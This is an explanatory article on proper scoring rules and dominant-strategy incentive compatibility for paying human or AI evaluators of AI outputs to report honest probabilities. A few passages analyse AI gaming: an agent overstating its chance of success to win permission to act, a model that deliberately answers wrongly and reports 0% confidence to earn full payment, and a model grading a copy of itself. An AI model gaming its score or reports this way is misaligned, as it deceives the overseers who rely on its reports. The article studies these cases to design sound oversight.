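# Paying evaluators of AI systems for honest reports: proper scoring rules and the dominant-strategy results for a single evaluator

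## The problem: an evaluator whose judgement cannot be seen

Companies that build AI systems need judgements of what those systems produce, which may come from a contractor or a second AI model. The most useful judgement is often a probability, such as an 80% chance that an answer is correct or a 95% chance that code is safe to run. A scoring rule is a formula that sets the evaluator's payment based on the stated probability and the truth, once it is known. Under some scoring rules, which statisticians call proper, evaluators cannot expect to earn more by stating a probability other than the one they believe.

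The idea comes from weather forecasting. A review of the field, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), says that in 1950 Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the general idea back at least to Good in 1952, and the word "proper" apparently to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. Economists later used the same rules to find out what people believe.

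### The setting

An AI system produces an output, such as an answer to a medical question. An evaluator, who may be a person or another model, examines the answer and privately assigns a probability p to its being correct. The evaluator then states a report r, also between 0 and 1. The outcome y later becomes known, and is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was not. The principal, the party that sets the payment rule and uses the report, then pays the evaluator an amount that depends on r and y. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, gives a timeline for such arrangements in which the principal posts the rule first. The evaluator therefore knows, when choosing r, what every possible report would earn in either case.

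*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a classroom example. Students state how likely it is that a classmate's homework is correct. The instructor spot-checks the homework and scores each student by comparing the stated probability with what the check found.

The principal sees the report r and the outcome y but never the evaluator's belief p, and a single outcome cannot expose a false report. If the answer proves correct, an evaluator who believed 70% and reported 100% looks better than one who believed 70% and reported it. The principal also cannot see how hard the evaluator worked. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study the people who label training data for language models, and start from the fact that the company cannot observe an annotator's commitment to the task. They say the industry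 relies on an honor code or on cumbersome checking by experts.

A second problem with AI evaluators is that their beliefs can be inaccurate, which is easy to confuse with dishonesty. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that language models used as judges are badly overconfident when developers read the verdict off the probabilities the model assigns to its next token (the next fragment of text). By the paper's standard, about 80% of the responses given a score of 0.8 should be correct. Meeting that standard takes knowledge as well as honesty, because an evaluator can report exactly what it believes and still be wrong far too often. A payment rule of the kind described below makes the evaluator's report match its belief. It doesn't ensure that the belief is accurate, though better-informed evaluators do earn more on average.

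### Three payments that do not work

The simplest payment is a fixed fee. In the human evaluation for *A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (2026), five students rated the outputs of language models for 0.5 dollars per example. The researchers timed themselves on the task and set the rate so that the students would earn at least the minimum wage. That is a fair wage for the time, but a fixed fee pays the same whether or not the evaluator reports honestly, so any small motive to report something else, such as the wish to finish quickly or to please, is enough to change the report.

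An obvious improvement is to pay for confidence in the right direction: r if the output is correct and 1 − r if it is not. A report of 0.9 then earns 0.9 when the answer is right and only 0.1 when it is wrong, which looks like a sensible reward for accuracy. Take an evaluator who believes the answer is 70% likely to be correct. Their expected pay, weighting each case by their own belief, is

0.7 × r + 0.3 × (1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r.

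The expected payment rises with the reported probability r, up to r = 1. An honest report of 0.7 earns 0.58 on average, while a report of 1 earns 0.70, so an evaluator who wants the most money will report 1.

For any belief p, not just 70%, the expected pay is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r, which is a straight line in r. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), writing the rule as a penalty to be minimised in *Properization*, show that the best report is therefore 0 when p is below one half and 1 when it is above. At exactly one half, every report earns the same. The principal receives "100%" both from an evaluator who is nearly certain and from one who thinks the answer only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and so cannot tell which answers need a second look. Charging the evaluator for the absolute difference between r and y has the same defect, because with only two outcomes it amounts to the same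 rule. Gneiting and Raftery write that the version for continuous quantities, in which the forecaster earns the probability density placed on the value that occurs, is "not a proper scoring rule, despite its intuitive appeal".

If evaluators are going to round their reports to 0 or 1 anyway, a principal might stop trying to elicit exact probabilities and pay 1 for a report on the correct side of one half and 0 otherwise. This pays evaluators by their accuracy rate. Brehmer and Gneiting derive this rule from the previous one by replacing each report with the one a self-interested forecaster would have made. Every report above one half now brings an evaluator who believes 70% the same expected payment of 0.7, so they have no reason to exaggerate, but also no reason to report 70% rather than 55% or 99%.

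### A payment that works

Suppose instead that the principal pays 1 − (r − y)², which is 1 minus the square of the distance between the report and the truth. For a belief of 70%, the expected pay under this rule and the straight-line rule compares as follows.

| Report r | Expected pay, r if correct and 1 − r if not | Expected pay, 1 − (r − y)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
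| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Only the position of the highest figure in each column matters, because the principal can scale a payment up or down. The highest figure in the middle column is in the bottom row, where the evaluator reports certainty, and the highest in the right-hand column is at a report of 0.7, the evaluator's actual belief.

Under the squared rule, a small exaggeration lowers the evaluator's expected payment. Moving the report from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the payment for a correct answer from 0.91 to 0.96, a gain of 0.05, but lowers the payment for a wrong answer from 0.51 to 0.36, a loss of 0.15. The evaluator thinks the answer is 70% likely to be correct, so the expected change is 0.7 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.15 = −0.01. Moving from 0.6 to 0.7 instead raises the expected payment by 0.01. Because of the squaring, each further step toward certainty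 gains less if the answer is correct and loses more if it is wrong, and the expected gain and loss balance exactly where the report equals the belief. Under the straight-line rule, a step of 0.1 gains or loses 0.1 wherever it begins, so for this evaluator they never balance.

A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the evaluator believes, reporting that belief gives an expected score at least as high as any other report. It is strictly proper if the honest report always gives a higher expected score than any other. The fixed fee and payment by accuracy rate are proper but not strictly proper, because under each of them many dishonest reports do as well as the honest one. The rule that pays r or 1 − r is not proper. Brier's squared rule is strictly proper, as are many others.

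A penalty of one hundredth is small for overstating one's confidence by ten points. The scale of the payments doesn't change which report is best, but it matters a good deal in practice.

### Best for whom, and on what condition

Economists use the term *type* for the private information that distinguishes one possible evaluator from another. In the example, the type is the evaluator's belief, so an evaluator who thinks 70% and one who thinks 40% are different types. The type can also be something else the principal cannot see, such as how well informed the evaluator is, and the report is then a claim to be of a certain type.

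A strategy is dominant if it is best for a participant no matter what the others do. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, the dominant strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. With a single evaluator there are no other participants, so the requirement becomes that honest reporting is best for every type of evaluator, whatever anyone believes about which types are common. A payment rule that meets this requirement is called dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC).

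"Best" has to mean best in expectation, given the evaluator's own beliefs. An evaluator who honestly reports 0.7 on an answer that turns out to be wrong receives 0.51, but would have received the full 1 by reporting 0. In this respect the guarantee is weaker than in the auction, where a bidder who bid their true value never finds, once the bids are revealed, that another bid would have left them better off.

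A guarantee that honesty is optimal for every type of evaluator is much stronger than one that holds on average over types. Suppose that under some rule, nine evaluators in ten lose 0.02 each by exaggerating and the tenth gains 0.05. The average loss from exaggerating is 0.013, so a principal who looked only at the average would call the rule safe. But the tenth evaluator knows it would gain, so it exaggerates. In the oversight of AI systems, that evaluator could easily be the one whose honest report the principal most needs, and the principal may have no sound basis for guessing how common such evaluators are. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026) therefore requires honesty to be optimal for every type, "not merely in expectation over a prior", where a prior is the principal's assumed distribution of types.

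Another weaker kind of guarantee makes one party's honesty depend on the honesty of others. Peer prediction methods offer this guarantee when nobody can establish the truth and the principal scores participants by comparing their answers with one another. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models, and proves that honest answering is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that a participant who expects everyone else to be honest cannot gain by being dishonest. It also proves that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payoff. This gives participants a reason to settle on the honest equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out that a participant who expects the others to lie could gain by lying too. The paper also covers experts who report probabilities, and the proof for them takes only one line because a strictly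 proper scoring rule already secures their honesty.

What the single evaluator has in place of honest peers is a truth that eventually comes out. The dominant-strategy guarantee rests on it.

### Judging oneself and judging others

The phrase "scored oversight" comes from the title of Lovén's July 2026 paper, where the scored party is an AI system that reports private information. The system's type is a number for how much its information sharpens predictions beyond a public baseline, and its report is a claimed value of that number. The protocol requires it to take part. Lovén regards the dominant-strategy property as a classical result that follows when the scoring rule is strictly proper and no two types make the same prediction.

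A more ordinary form of self-report is a model that answers a question and states its confidence in the answer, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The evaluator can also be a third party. Lu and colleagues' students grade one another's homework, and *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) trains a verifier, a model that rates from 0 to 10 how likely a response is to be correct. The mathematics is the same in all these cases, because the expected payment depends on the belief, the report and the rule, not on who wrote the answer.

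The cases differ in what the evaluator stands to gain besides its score. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, describe an AI agent that reports its chance of succeeding at some action, receives a proper score for the report, and also receives permission to act if the reported chance is high enough. Suppose the agent believes its chance is 70% but must report at least 80% to get permission. Under the squared rule, as the table shows, claiming 80% lowers its expected score by 0.01, so it will make the false claim whenever permission is worth more to it than that. A contractor who checks a stranger's answers ordinarily gains nothing from approving them, but this depends on the circumstances. A student may be grading a friend, and a model may be grading a copy of itself. Lovén's own result leaves aside any incentive that does not come from the score.

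A model that reports its confidence in its own answer can also affect whether that answer is correct. Under the squared rule alone, it can deliberately give a wrong answer, honestly report a 0% chance that it is correct, and receive the full payment of 1. If it instead makes an honest attempt with a 70% chance of success and reports 70%, its expected payment is 0.79. Anyone who scores a model on its confidence in its own work must therefore reward the work as well. A third party who only reads the answer cannot change it to make the outcome easier to predict.

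Human annotators are paid money, which can include bonuses as well as fixed fees. Liu and colleagues analyse a contract that pays annotators a base salary, plus a bonus if they pass a test built on golden questions, which are items chosen to reveal how carefully someone is working. They also ran experiments with paid participants on the online platform Prolific. When the evaluator is an AI model, its developer instead uses the score as the reward in training, which is the number that the training process adjusts the model to increase.

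## Choosing the scoring rule and the size of the payment

Brier's squared rule is one of infinitely many strictly proper rules. Since honest reporting is best under all of them, the principal has to choose among them on other grounds, mainly how much the evaluator loses by reporting falsely and how large, or how negative, a payment can become.

### The formulas

For a yes/no question, let r be the reported probability that the answer is correct. The best-known rules pay as follows.

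| Rule | Pay if the answer is correct | Pay if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Brier (quadratic) | 1 − (1 − r)² | 1 − r² |
| Logarithmic | ln r | ln(1 − r) |
| Spherical | r / √(r² + (1 − r)²) | (1 − r) / √(r² + (1 − r)²) |
| Pseudospherical, power α > 1 | r^(α−1) / N | (1 − r)^(α−1) / N |

In the last row, N stands for (r^α + (1 − r)^α)^((α−1)/α).

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a penalty meant to stop forecasters from changing their forecasts to get a better score. It adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the penalty in the table. In the paper's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the average penalty was 0.19. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have averaged 0.42.

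The statistician I. J. Good published the logarithmic rule in 1952. People generally credit Brier with the first strictly proper rule, but in his lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, Border calls Brier's argument hard to follow and credits Good with a proof for the logarithmic rule.

Good also proposed the pseudospherical rule, in 1971. Lovén uses it for the oversight of AI systems and calls it the power-p rule. Here α denotes the power, because p already stands for the evaluator's belief. At α = 2 the rule is the spherical rule, and as α falls toward 1 it approaches the logarithmic rule, after suitable rescaling. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches payment by accuracy rate, so a very high power is a poor choice for a principal who wants exact probabilities.

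Often there are more than two possible outcomes. An evaluator might sort an output into "safe", "borderline" and "unsafe", and report a probability for each. Write the reports as r₁ to rₘ, adding up to 1, and suppose that outcome i occurs. The payments, in the form Gneiting and Raftery give them, are:

- Brier: 2rᵢ − (r₁² + … + rₘ²) − 1
- Logarithmic: ln rᵢ
- Spherical: rᵢ / √(r₁² + … + rₘ²)
- Pseudospherical: rᵢ^(α−1) / (r₁^α + … + rₘ^α)^((α−1)/α)

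With two outcomes, this version of the Brier rule pays −2(r − y)². It doubles the earlier rule's penalty and starts from 0 instead of 1, but neither change affects which report is best.

### One construction for all of them

All these rules come from a single recipe. McCarthy stated it in 1956 (without proof, according to Border), and Savage developed it in 1971 as part of a theory of subjective probability. Hendrickson and Buehler generalised McCarthy's result in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971), and the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* credits the complete version to Gneiting and Raftery (2007).

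Draw a curve G above the probabilities from 0 to 1. The curve must be strictly convex, which means that it bends upward everywhere and has no straight stretches. When the evaluator reports r, draw the straight line that touches the curve at r, its tangent. Once the outcome is known, pay the height of that line at 1 if the answer was correct, and its height at 0 if it was not. With G′(r) for the slope of the curve at r, the payments are

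S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r).

An evaluator with belief p expects to receive p times the tangent's height at 1 plus (1 − p) times its height at 0. Because the tangent is straight, this average equals its height at p. Choosing a report means choosing a tangent, so the evaluator wants the one that is highest at p. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so only the tangent drawn at p reaches the curve there. Reporting p therefore gives the evaluator a higher expected payment than any other report.

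The Brier rule comes from the curve G(p) = 1 − p + p². At a report of 0.8, the curve has height 0.84 and slope 0.6. The tangent at that point reaches 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.96 at p = 1, which is the payment for a correct answer, and 0.84 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.36 at p = 0, which is the payment for an incorrect one. An evaluator whose belief is 0.7 expects 0.78 from reporting 0.8, the height of the tangent at 0.7, and 0.79 from reporting 0.7, the height of the curve there. The logarithmic rule comes from G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and the spherical rule from G(p) = √(p² + (1 − p)²).

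The recipe also works in reverse. Under any proper rule, the expected pay from a fixed report is a straight line in the evaluator's belief, and an honest evaluator always receives the highest of these lines. The upper edge of a collection of straight lines is convex. G is therefore what an honest evaluator expects to earn at each belief, and a principal can design a rule by deciding on those earnings first. (Where authors count penalties instead of payments, as *Proper Calibeating* (2026) does, the picture is upside down and the curve is concave.)

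### What a false report costs

The evaluator who believes p and reports r loses the gap, at p, between the curve and the tangent drawn at r:

G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r).

This is the Bregman loss. For the Brier curve it is (1 − p + p²) − (1 − r + r²) − (2r − 1)(p − r), which simplifies to (p − r)². *LLM eBay* (2026), a design for a marketplace in fine-tuned language models, has the same result for reports made up of several numbers: the expected penalty is the squared distance between the report and the truth. For the logarithmic rule the loss is

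p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)),

which information theorists call the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

For an evaluator who believes 70%, the expected payments are as follows, with the Bregman loss in brackets.

| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 (0.040) | −0.693 (0.082) | 0.707 (0.054) |
| 0.7 | 0.790 (0) | −0.611 (0) | 0.762 (0) |
| 0.8 | 0.780 (0.010) | −0.639 (0.028) | 0.752 (0.010) |
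| 1.0 | 0.700 (0.090) | minus infinity | 0.700 (0.062) |

An evaluator who believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 0.8 loses, on average, 0.01 of the stake under the Brier rule and about 0.028 units under the logarithmic rule. The principal decides how many dollars a logarithmic unit is worth, so the larger figure is not evidence of a stronger incentive.

Under the Brier rule, an evaluator who believes 90% and reports 99% loses as much on average as one who believes 99% and reports 90%. Savage showed that no other rule for yes/no questions has this symmetry, as Bickel (2007) recounts in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected loss is 0.144 for the overstatement and 0.071 for the understatement. A principal who worries more about overconfident approval than about excessive caution may prefer the logarithmic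 rule.

### How much money stands behind honesty

If a principal pays 10 × (1 − (r − y)²) dollars per item, exaggerating by ten percentage points lowers the evaluator's expected payment by 10 cents. Exaggerating by five points lowers it by 2.5 cents, and by one point, a tenth of a cent. Even a weak motive to report the higher number can outweigh a 10-cent loss.

Other smooth rules have the same problem. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains why with a Taylor expansion. Expected pay peaks when the report is honest, so its slope there is zero. For small errors, the loss is roughly half the curvature of G times the square of the error, so halving the error divides the loss by about four. Lovén finds the same quadratic loss when the report is a claimed type rather than a probability.

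The principal can raise the stake, but the stake needed grows quickly as the exaggeration gets smaller. A ten-point exaggeration costs the evaluator one dollar when the stake is 100 dollars per item, but for a five-point exaggeration to cost that much, the stake must be 400 dollars.

Most of this money does not depend on what the evaluator knows. With a 10-dollar stake, someone who reports 50% without reading the answer receives 7.50 every time, and an honest evaluator expects between 7.50 and 10. The principal could subtract 7.50 from every payment, so that reporting 50% without reading earns nothing. A false report would still reduce the evaluator's expected payment by the same amount, but an evaluator who was certain and wrong would owe 7.50. If contractors cannot be asked to pay money back, the principal should not make this subtraction. For any bounded rule that includes fines, adding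 the largest possible fine to every payment ensures that no payment is negative.

### Where on the scale errors cost most

Bickel compares rules by stretching and shifting each one so that full confidence in the right answer earns 1 and a report of 50% earns 0. On that scale, exaggerating by ten percentage points lowers the expected score by these amounts.

| Belief and report | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
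|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 0.50, reports 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.047 |
| Believes 0.70, reports 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.033 |
| Believes 0.89, reports 0.99 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.019 |

At a belief of 70%, the rules hardly differ in how much the exaggeration costs the evaluator. Near certainty, it costs about six times as much under the logarithmic rule as under the Brier rule, and about half as much under the spherical rule as under the Brier rule. MacKay suggests the spherical rule for finely balanced questions, such as whether a coin is slightly biased.

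The drawback of the logarithmic rule's severity is that its penalties have no limit. On Bickel's scale, an evaluator who is certain and wrong scores −3 under the Brier rule and about −2.4 under the spherical rule, but minus infinity under the logarithmic rule.

Bounded payments limit the total incentive a principal can spread across the scale. The slope of the tangent equals the payment for a correct answer minus the payment for an incorrect one. If all payments lie between 0 and 1, the slope must lie between −1 and 1, so it can rise by at most 2 from one end of the scale to the other. The Brier rule uses this full rise and spreads it evenly. Any other rule with payments in the same range that penalizes small errors more in one part of the scale must penalize them less in another.

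This matters for rare harms. Suppose an evaluator believes there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a piece of code will do serious damage, but reports one in a million. With a 10-dollar Brier stake, the false report lowers the evaluator's expected payment by about a thousandth of a cent. Under the logarithmic rule, at 10 dollars per unit, it lowers it by about 6 cents. That is still little, and the evaluator must be able to cover a loss of 138 dollars if the damage occurs.

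MacKay also gives an asymmetric rule for events like earthquakes. If q is the reported probability of the event, the forecaster receives 1 − q if the event does not happen and 1 − q + ln q if it does. Understating a small risk costs the forecaster almost exactly as much as under the logarithmic rule, but the severe penalties apply only at the low end of the scale. A forecaster who raises the report from one in a million to one in ten gives up almost a tenth of the usual payment but faces a far smaller fine if the earthquake comes.

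### Several outcomes and several judgements

With more than two outcomes, the logarithmic and Brier rules can rank two reports differently. In an example of MacKay's, Brazil beats Ghana. One forecaster had given 50% to a Brazil win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another had given 55%, 45% and 0. The logarithmic rule ranks the second forecast higher because it put more probability on what happened. The Brier rule ranks it slightly lower because that rule also depends on how each forecaster divided the remaining probability. With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic rule and its rescaled versions are the only proper rules that depend solely on the probability given to the actual outcome. That makes it easier to explain to evaluators why they lost money.

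Scoring rules mostly agree on how to rank people when scores are added up over many items. In a decision analysis course at Stanford, students assigned probabilities to the four answers of each exam question. Bickel rescored five years of these exams, taken by 1,030 students, under the Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules. The correlation between two rules' rankings was as low as 0.906 on single questions, but at least 0.991 for every pair on whole exams. A principal who pays for hundreds of judgements can therefore give more weight to the size of the fines than to differences in ranking when choosing a rule.

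When the outcomes are ordered grades, say from 1 to 5, a principal may want to pay more for a near miss than for a report that is far off. None of the rules above does this. If the true grade is 5, a confident report of 4 and a confident report of 1 receive the same Brier score. The continuous ranked probability score, which Gneiting and Raftery discuss, adds up the Brier scores for whether the grade is at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 5. The report of 4 is wrong on only one of these four questions, while the report of 1 is wrong on all of them.

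An evaluator may also judge several features of one output. *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) gives the example of a homework rubric with separate marks for the statement of the result, the proof and the clarity. Each mark θ lies between 0 and 1, and the evaluator reports the mark they expect. The rule 1 − (r − θ)² works here too, because the expected score is highest when the report r is the mean of the evaluator's belief about θ. A report 0.1 away from that mean again lowers the expected score by 0.01.

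The simplest way to combine the marks is to average their scores. Any average of strictly proper rules, weighted or not, is strictly proper as long as every weight is positive. Lu and colleagues use this freedom to fit a proper rule to the scores that instructors gave to peer reviews, so that honest reporting still maximizes the expected payment and the payment reflects what the instructors thought important.

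Wu and Hartline also test a method that scores the evaluator only on the feature where their stated beliefs imply the highest expected score. This gives evaluators a stronger reason to investigate at least one feature carefully, but the scores are noisier than an average. The method is also not strictly proper, because an evaluator who is 95% sure of the result and 60% sure of the proof will be scored on the result, and can report 55% for the proof without changing their score.

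### Caps, pass marks and prizes

Multiplying every payment by 50, or adding 3 dollars to each, changes the expected pay of all reports in the same way, so the honest report still has the highest expected pay. The added amount can depend on the outcome, as long as it does not depend on the report. Most other adjustments change how the reports rank by expected pay.

If every item is guaranteed to pay at least half the stake, an evaluator who is 70% confident will claim certainty under the Brier rule, because the guarantee removes part of the fine for overconfidence. The guarantee doesn't change the expected payment for an honest report, which is still 0.79, since that report pays 0.51 even if the answer is wrong. A report of 100% now pays 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.85. Under the logarithmic rule, capping the fine at 2 units has the same effect on this evaluator, who expects −0.60 from claiming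 certainty and −0.61 from honesty.

A principal can limit the fines more safely by restricting the range of reports. If evaluators may only report probabilities between 1% and 99%, the largest logarithmic fine is about 4.6 units, and adding that amount to each payment keeps the total from going below zero. An evaluator's expected pay falls steadily as the report moves away from their belief in either direction. Evaluators whose beliefs lie inside the permitted range therefore report them exactly, and the rest report the nearest permitted probability.

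Paying a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark can also reward dishonest reports. Suppose the principal pays 10 dollars for any Brier score of at least 0.95. An evaluator who is 70% confident that an answer is correct can never earn the bonus by reporting 70%, which scores at most 0.91, but can earn it by reporting 80% if the answer is correct. MacKay advises making any bonus proportional to the score.

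Paying for improvement over a baseline by subtracting the baseline's score preserves the incentive to report honestly, because the evaluator's report does not affect that score. Meteorologists often also divide by the baseline's penalty to get a skill score, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper. Suppose the baseline forecast for a single answer is 90%. Its squared error is 0.01 if the answer is correct and 0.81 if it is not, so dividing by it makes the evaluator's squared error count 81 times as much when the answer is correct. An evaluator who believes the answer is 70% likely to be correct then does best by reporting more than 99%. Murphy showed in 1973 that for the Brier rule the gain from misreporting in this way becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

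When a single prize goes to the best score, the evaluator cares about beating a rival, not about the size of the score. If two evaluators judge one answer and the rival reports 70%, any report above 70% wins whenever the answer is correct. An evaluator who also believes 70% therefore has a 70% chance of winning by exaggerating slightly, but only a 50% chance by reporting honestly, because a coin toss would settle the tie. Witkowski, Freeman and Vaughan (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, observe that forecasters can often improve their chances by reporting more extreme beliefs. A single prize can also encourage caution. MacKay was leading a World Cup prediction tournament with a few games to go and switched to more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones to protect the lead.

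The principal can offer a prize without discouraging honesty if the scores determine only each evaluator's chance of winning it. With two evaluators and Brier scores between 0 and 1, the principal can give the first a chance of one half plus half the difference between their score and the second's. Each evaluator's chance of winning then rises linearly with their own score, so reporting honestly is again the best strategy, but the more accurate evaluator sometimes loses. The first mechanism that Witkowski and colleagues propose gives the most accurate forecaster a better chance than anyone else. They prove that with one event and two forecasters, under mild technical conditions, no other incentive-compatible mechanism gives that forecaster a higher chance.

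## Proving that honesty is best for every belief

The tangent construction produces every proper scoring rule, and the same proof applies to auctions. The proof starts from an exact statement of what a proper rule guarantees.

### What dominance means with one evaluator

Write S(r, y) for the payment when the report is r and the outcome is y. With a single evaluator, honest reporting is a dominant strategy if, for every belief p and every report r,

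p·S(p, 1) + (1 − p)·S(p, 0) ≥ p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0).

For a strictly proper rule, the left side is larger whenever r differs from p. The inequality does not depend on how common each belief is or how the evaluator arrived at p.

No useful rule can go further and make the honest report pay the most whatever the outcome. Suppose one evaluator believes an answer is 70% likely to be correct, another believes 40%, and the answer proves correct. The honest report pays the first evaluator the most only if S(0.7, 1) is at least S(0.4, 1), and pays the second the most only if S(0.4, 1) is at least S(0.7, 1), so the two payments must be equal. The same argument works for any two beliefs and for incorrect answers, so the payment cannot depend on the report. Under a strictly proper rule it does depend on the report, and anyone who reported less than 100% on a correct answer would have earned more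 by reporting 100%.

Bidders in a second-price auction can have the stronger guarantee because their private information affects what they actually receive. An object worth 10 to the winner is still worth 10 after the auction. An evaluator's belief affects only the payment they expect, so two evaluators who make the same report on the same answer get the same payment, even if one of them was lying.

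### Every honest rule comes from a convex function

*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) proves a theorem that covers both scoring rules and auctions. In its model, a single agent of type t reports a type t′ and expects a payment A(t′, t). The theorem mainly requires that, for any fixed report, the expected payment is a straight-line function of the true type. Scoring rules always meet this requirement because p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0) is a straight line in p. With more than two outcomes, the type is a list of probabilities and the line becomes a plane.

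The theorem is that honesty is best for every type if and only if there is a convex function G for which

A(t′, t) = G(t′) + d(t′)·(t − t′),

where d(t′) is the slope of a line that touches G at t′ and never rises above it. On a smooth curve, that line is the tangent. At a kink, many lines touch the curve without crossing it, and the principal may use any of them. Mathematicians call their slopes subgradients.

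One direction of the proof repeats the tangent argument. An evaluator with belief t who reports t′ instead earns the value at t of a line that is nowhere above G. That value is at most G(t), the amount an honest report earns.

For the other direction, suppose honesty is best under some rule, and let G(t) be the most that type t can expect from any report. G is convex because it is the upper edge of a collection of straight lines, one for each report. The line for report t′ meets G at t′ because honesty is best, and it never rises above G because G is the most that any report can achieve. The line therefore has the form that the theorem requires.

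The second half of the proof is more useful to a designer because it shows that any payment formula that does not come from a convex function gives some evaluator a reason to lie.

A rule can give honest evaluators a convex earnings curve and still reward dishonesty. Under the rule that pays r for a correct answer and 1 − r for an incorrect one, an honest evaluator expects p² + (1 − p)², which is convex. At p = 0.7 this curve has slope 0.8, but the two payments for a report of 0.7 differ by only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The line showing the expected payment for that report at each belief therefore crosses the curve instead of being tangent to it, and the evaluator gains by exaggerating. A principal who wants honest evaluators to earn exactly these amounts can use the curve's tangents to set the payments. A report of 0.7 then pays 0.82 or 0.02, which still averages 0.58 for an evaluator who believes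 70%. This is the Brier rule with its payments doubled and 1 subtracted.

If G is straight over a range of beliefs, one line touches the curve along the whole range, so an evaluator with any belief in that range expects the same payment for reporting any other belief in it. For example, paying by accuracy rate gives a V-shaped curve equal to the larger of p and 1 − p, and all beliefs above one half lie on the same arm of the V.

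### Gaps between beliefs and small lies

Frongillo and Kash show that assuming some beliefs never occur gives the principal no new rules to choose from. If evaluators only think in whole percentage points, for example, a rule has fewer possible lies to deter, but the payments must still come from a convex function defined on mixtures of the permitted beliefs as well as on the beliefs themselves. This is because the construction of G in the proof works for both. The same is true when every evaluator's belief is known to be a bell curve, even though a mixture of two different bell curves is generally not a bell curve.

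They also prove that a rule is proper if it deters small lies at every belief, provided that the possible beliefs leave no gaps. This makes a complicated payment formula easier to check by computer, because each belief only has to be compared with its neighbours. But the check must cover the whole scale. For example, if the Brier rule is changed so that every item pays at least half the stake, an evaluator who believes 60% expects 0.760 of the stake from honesty, slightly less from claiming 65%, and 0.800 from claiming certainty. Testing small lies only at 60% would miss this problem, but testing them at 80% would reveal it, because claiming 81% there raises the expected payment from 0.868 to 0.871.

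### The kinship with auctions

Economists had reached a version of this theorem by studying sales. Suppose a seller offers a divisible good to one buyer, who values each unit at t. The buyer reports a value t′, receives the quantity q(t′) and pays the price π(t′). The buyer's gain is t·q(t′) − π(t′), a straight line in t whose slope is the quantity. Myerson showed in 1981 that honesty is best for every buyer exactly when the quantity never falls as the reported value rises and the price is

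π(t) = t·q(t) − ∫₀ᵗ q(s) ds + a constant.

Frongillo and Kash derive this as a corollary. The slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, which gives the condition on quantities, and integrating the slope gives the price formula.

The Brier rule is a sale of this kind. The evaluator receives 1 if the answer is wrong and nothing if it is correct, whatever they report. They also buy tickets that each pay 1 if the answer is correct, and a report of r buys 2r tickets for a total price of r². An evaluator who reports 0.7 therefore buys 1.4 tickets for 0.49. They end up with 1.4 − 0.49 = 0.91 if the answer is correct and 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 if it is wrong, which are the Brier payments. The marginal price per ticket rises as the evaluator buys more, and equals r at a report of r. An evaluator who believes the answer is 70% likely to be correct values each ticket at 0.70, so they stop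 buying at a report of 0.7. Putting q(t) = 2t into Myerson's formula gives the same total price, 2t² − t² = t².

Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in an auction with several bidders if each bidder does best by bidding honestly, whatever the others bid. If the highest rival bid in a second-price auction is 6, an honest bidder who values the object at t has a payoff curve that is 0 up to t = 6 and t − 6 beyond it. Each set of rival bids gives such a curve, and every curve must pass the single-agent test, whereas a lone evaluator has only one curve to test.

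Frongillo and Kash describe scoring rules as the duals of auctions and similar mechanisms. A bidder privately knows the value of each outcome and the mechanism sets the probabilities, whereas an evaluator privately knows the probabilities and the scoring rule sets the values. Their conversion turns the logarithmic rule into a lottery that picks each option with probability proportional to e raised to its reported value.

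### Asking for something other than a probability

A principal may not need to know the evaluator's whole belief. Frongillo and Kash credit Osband (1985) and Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008) with first posing the general question of which features of a belief a principal can pay an evaluator to report honestly. Such features are called elicitable.

Suppose the principal only wants to know whether an answer is at least 80% likely to be correct. The principal pays the evaluator nothing for "no". For "yes", the principal pays 1 if the answer is correct and charges 4 if it is not. If the evaluator believes the answer is correct with probability p, the expected payment for "yes" is p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, which is positive exactly when p is above 0.8.

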